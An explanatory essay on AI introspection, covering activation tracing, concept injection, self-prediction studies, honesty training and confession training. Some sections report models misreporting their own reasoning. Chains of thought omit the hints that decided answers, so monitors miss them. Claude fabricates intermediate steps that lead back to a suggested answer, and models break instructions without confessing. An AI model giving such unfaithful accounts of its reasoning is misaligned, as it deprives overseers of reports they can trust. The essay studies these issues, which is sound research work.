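The researchers also traced Claude's answer in the conversation and found the same features, so Claude had not switched methods there. They confirmed that the memorised fact affects Claude's output elsewhere. In a journal citation, the feature for this fact helped predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the year changed to 1998.

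Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. Its explanation therefore resembles an answer from the human simulator in the vault. It is what a person would probably say, and nothing suggests that Claude consulted its own calculation to produce it.

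There are two reasons for caution. The tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and even then it captures only part of the computation, so it cannot rule out a carrying step somewhere else. The question "how did you get that?" is also ambiguous. The schoolbook method is correct as a justification of the answer and false only as a description of what happened inside the model.

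### What a report needs to count as introspection

A self-report should meet at least three conditions to count as introspection. It must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. And it must draw on more than an observer could infer from the text alone.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives examples that meet some of these conditions but not others. A model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model is correct, but it may have learned the sentence in training. A model that notices it has been manipulated into breaking its rules may have worked this out by reading its own strange replies, as anyone else could.

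Philosophers use the term *privileged access* for a way of knowing your own mind that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know you are hungry without observing your own behavior, whereas other people have to infer it from your expression or what you say.

Lindsey adds the stricter condition that a model must internally represent the fact that it is in a certain state before reporting that state. If researchers stimulate the concept of love in a model and ask what it is thinking about, it might fail this condition by beginning "I am thinking about" and then producing "love" only because that word has become more likely. Lindsey does not claim to have shown directly that any model meets this condition.

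### Models that predict their own answers

If a model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) tested this by fine-tuning models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether their answer to a prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. A second model was then trained on the first model's behaviour and asked the same questions about it. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly roughly half the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly only about a third of the time.

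This is evidence that the model used information that was not in its recorded behaviour. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model could have simulated its own answer and then described the result. That would be privileged access, because no other model can run the same computation so easily, but it would not require the model to represent anything about its own states.

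*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a similar advantage for explanations. It measured how much a model's explanation of its own behaviour helped other models predict what that model would do. The model's own explanations helped more than those from outside models that had seen only its inputs and outputs, even when the outside models were stronger. Models that write out their reasoning could have used that text to explain their behaviour, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out their reasoning, also had an advantage.

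Other tests found no advantage. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes that some of the models that failed such tests were small.

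Another test uses language models' temperature setting, which is like the one in the learned version of Doom. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes later work by Song's group, which showed that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence rather than the setting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that models estimate their own temperature no better than they estimate other models', and concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

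Singh and colleagues found that the text could also explain some results that had seemed to require access to activations. In one earlier experiment, researchers used Llama 3.1 8B's activations to sort sentences about good and bad behaviour into two groups. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, but a probe that used only the initial representations of the words, before the model had processed them, did as well or better.

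Singh and colleagues then randomly shuffled the ethical labels used to define the groups, which removed any connection with the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the larger group. Its original success was therefore not evidence that it had access to its activations. It may still have had such access, since an arbitrary pattern may be harder to learn from a few examples.

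The same problem affected a test of whether models know how strongly they hold a belief. Researchers gave a model a false statement, for example that Rome is the capital of France, and used its activations to measure how far its own knowledge prevailed over the statement. The model then had to predict which of three categories the result fell into. On one version of the task, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while a probe that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time.

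### Concepts injected into activations

Lindsey's experiments avoid this problem by changing the model's activations and leaving the text alone. To find the pattern for a concept, he recorded the activations $h(w)$ when a model received the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word $w$, and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, while the model was answering a different question:

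$$v_w = h(w) - \bar h, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,v_w$$

In the prompt, researchers told the model that they might inject a thought into it, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the thought correctly. At the best layer and strength for the injection, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

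Lindsey ruled out some simpler explanations. The injections did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. The model might have claimed a detection only because this let it talk about the concept, so in another version of the experiment he let it talk about any topic if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of trials.

In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had influenced its wording even though the model did not report it. Successful reports often described how the injection felt, but Lindsey could not verify these descriptions and suspects they may be invented.

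In another experiment, Lindsey forced an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked about it. Claude usually called the word an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, whereas o3's answer about its prime number seems not to have. A report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong, as Claude's was about where the word came from.

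### Whether detecting an injection is introspection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on models that outside researchers can examine. Under several wordings of the question, Gemma 3 27B and the larger Qwen3 235B detected some injections with no false alarms. This ability was absent before *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In another model, OLMo, it appeared when training began to use pairs of better and worse answers, but training on the better answers alone did not produce it.

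The researchers also found part of the mechanism. Some features in Gemma respond to disturbances in the activations and suppress a second group of features, which otherwise make the model answer "no". Injecting different concepts affects different features in the first group, but these suppress much the same features in the second. Largely separate features in later layers are used to name the concept. This helps explain why Gemma often detected an injection without identifying the concept. At one injection strength, it detected 10.8% of injections but both detected and correctly named only 4.6%.

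Singh and colleagues argue that a model could notice a disturbance in its activations without recognising that someone had altered them. In Lindsey's trials, the activations were unusual exactly when someone had altered them, so the results fit either explanation. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. In these trials, four openly available models often wrongly reported that their activations had been altered, even when the researchers had told them to distinguish the two cases.

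A simple program could report "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold. Its report would be accurate and depend on the activations, but few people would call it introspective. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* makes the related criticism that models detect an anomaly without having access to which concept was injected.

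These criticisms weaken the claim that models observe their own thoughts, but an anomaly detector could still be useful. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report simple signals that arise in their own activations, and found that the components that detect injected anomalies also help report these signals. The mechanism may therefore have a role beyond detecting artificially injected anomalies.

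### Which internal states a model can put into words

Anthropic researchers published a possible explanation for these mixed results in July 2026. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that a model can report only a small part of its activity. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to people, who can describe a plan but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

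The researchers looked for directions in the activations that make a model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later. For layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at one position affects the final layer at that position and all later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

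Combining $J_\ell$ with the step that turns final activations into words gives one direction per word. Averaging picks out concepts the model could mention in many contexts, not only those it is about to mention. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment, and the researchers call the part of the activity those few directions account for the *J-space*.

In a test of whether this part matters for self-report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, its chosen item was swapped for another. Exchanging the full word directions, for instance soccer for rugby, put the new item among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

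They then split the ordinary representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part worked in 5%, even though both changes were scaled to the same size. When they also stopped the outside part from affecting the J-space, its remaining effect disappeared.

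The method selects directions by their effect on words, so some connection with speech was inevitable. The comparison between the two parts is more informative, because both came from the same concept and could have affected the report equally. The method mainly covers concepts that a single vocabulary item can express, so it probably misses some of what a model can report.

The J-space can also hold reasoning steps that the model does not write down. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying an unrelated sentence, they could read "nine" and then "seven" from successive layers. But a model can also use information that does not appear in the J-space. When a passage had to continue with an adjective, the model supplied one without the word "adjective" appearing there. When the researchers asked what part of speech came next, the word appeared while the model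 read the same passage.

This may explain the addition example, although that experiment used an older model. The features that combined a rough estimate with a final digit might never have entered the part of Claude's activity that supports reports. The adjective test also suggests that asking a question in advance can change what the model is able to report. If the question comes afterwards, the model may be unable to report what it did and have to construct an explanation instead.

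### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

A model that writes a chain of thought does not have to reconstruct its reasons afterwards, but it can still leave out the reason for its answer.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment from 2023 in which the correct answer to every example question was the first option. Models learned to favour the first option in new questions, but generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their choices.

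*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a similar test on models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer after the hint was added, the hint had presumably influenced it, so they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

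A monitor that reads the chain of thought to find out why a model acted would miss the decisive reason in most of these cases. Other parts of the reasoning may still have been true. A chain of thought is working text, and nobody had asked the models to list every influence on their answers. A hint might also make one option seem more plausible without the model representing the hint as a reason.

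Tracing a model's activations, instead of asking it, can sometimes show what it did. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a difficult calculation and a suggested answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the suggestion to write intermediate steps that led to it. For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the activations contained the step that Claude described.

### Training models to report honestly

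A model can give a false report because it says something other than what it believes, or because it has no accurate belief about what it did. Honesty training addresses the first problem, but it would not by itself correct Claude's account of how it adds if Claude has no accurate belief about that.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by comparing models' answers under pressure with their apparent beliefs. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Simple methods, such as altering a model's activations, improved honesty.

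In November 2025, Anthropic tested several methods for making models more honest, using models that generate statements they believe to be false. The methods that worked best were fine-tuning the models on general examples that discourage deception and prompting them to be honest. A model treated this way might be too unhelpful to release, for instance because it refuses to write fiction, but Anthropic notes that developers could still use it to investigate the original model.

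In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a confession, in which the model listed its instructions and said whether it had obeyed them. The confession earned reward only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Whether this is a good result depends on how often the model misbehaved overall. If it broke its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it failed to confess more than a fifth of those violations. The method also relies on the model recognising that it has done something wrong.

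Other training is meant to give a model better access to its own states. In one experiment that Singh and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using random weights, for example giving one feature of an option twice the importance of another. The models could then report the weights quite accurately. Since the weights were random, the models could not have taken them from human explanations. But they might have stored facts about themselves during training instead of observing their decisions as they made them.

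*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that a model needs much less data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model. It also proposes checking whether the same internal computation produces both a model's decision and its report of that decision. Claude's explanation of addition would presumably fail this test.

Even after training, a model's report can be accurate without coming from the state it describes, because the model may get the right answer some other way. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* addresses this by training models so that their reports depend on the signal they describe. Its tasks use simple signals that researchers can control, so they can check that dependence. A model's reasons for a complicated decision would be much harder to test.

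Training a model's reports can also change its behaviour. Researchers studying the J-space trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" from its J-space largely reversed the improvement. This is useful for shaping behaviour, but a developer who trains for better reports may also alter the states the reports describe.

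### How much a self-report is worth

A model's self-reports can be useful evidence even if the model does not introspect as people do. They are useful if they depend reliably on the model's states, as a thermometer's reading depends on temperature. Researchers can test this by creating known states in a model and measuring how often it reports them.

The injection tests on Gemma allow a rough calculation. Let $d$ be the rate at which the model reports an injection when there is one, $f$ the rate when there is none, and $b$ the share of cases with an injection. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a "yes" is correct is

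$$P(\text{injection}\mid\text{yes}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

If half of all cases contain an injection, the measured rates give these results:

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | $d$ | $f$ | Chance of an injection after "yes" | Chance after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% | 49% | 51% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% | close to 100% | 47% |
| With the tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 28% |

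Before post-training, the model's answer doesn't help show whether there was an injection. Afterwards, a "yes" is strong evidence of one, but a "no" barely changes the odds. For the third version, from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers removed a pattern of activity that makes the model refuse requests, because they suspected that training models to deny having thoughts also suppresses correct reports. The removal makes a "no" much more informative but adds some false alarms. If only 1% of cases contained an injection, a "yes" from this version would be right about 8% of the time.

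A sceptic can accept these figures and still argue that most self-reports imitate human accounts in the training data. Lindsey notes that this data gives models a "playbook" for acting as if they introspect. A model can describe a carried digit, a lost prime or a feeling of intrusion because people have written about such things, so even a detailed and convincing description is weak evidence that anything like it happened.

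Models learn the words they use to describe themselves from people, but their reports could still be informative. Children also learn to say "I'm hungry" from other people, and the sentence is informative because they tend to say it when they are hungry. But people also invent explanations for their own behaviour, as psychologists have known since the 1970s. For both people and models, a particular kind of report is informative only if it varies with the state it describes.

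The sceptic's better argument is that calibration may not carry over from one question to another. When Lindsey asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only two of 50 replies suggested that it was aware of the injected concept. Gemma gave no false alarms in its normal role as an assistant, but it began to falsely report injected concepts when the researchers presented the conversation as a story or named the speakers Alice and Bob. A model's good record on one question, in one role, is therefore little reason to trust its answers to other questions or in other roles.
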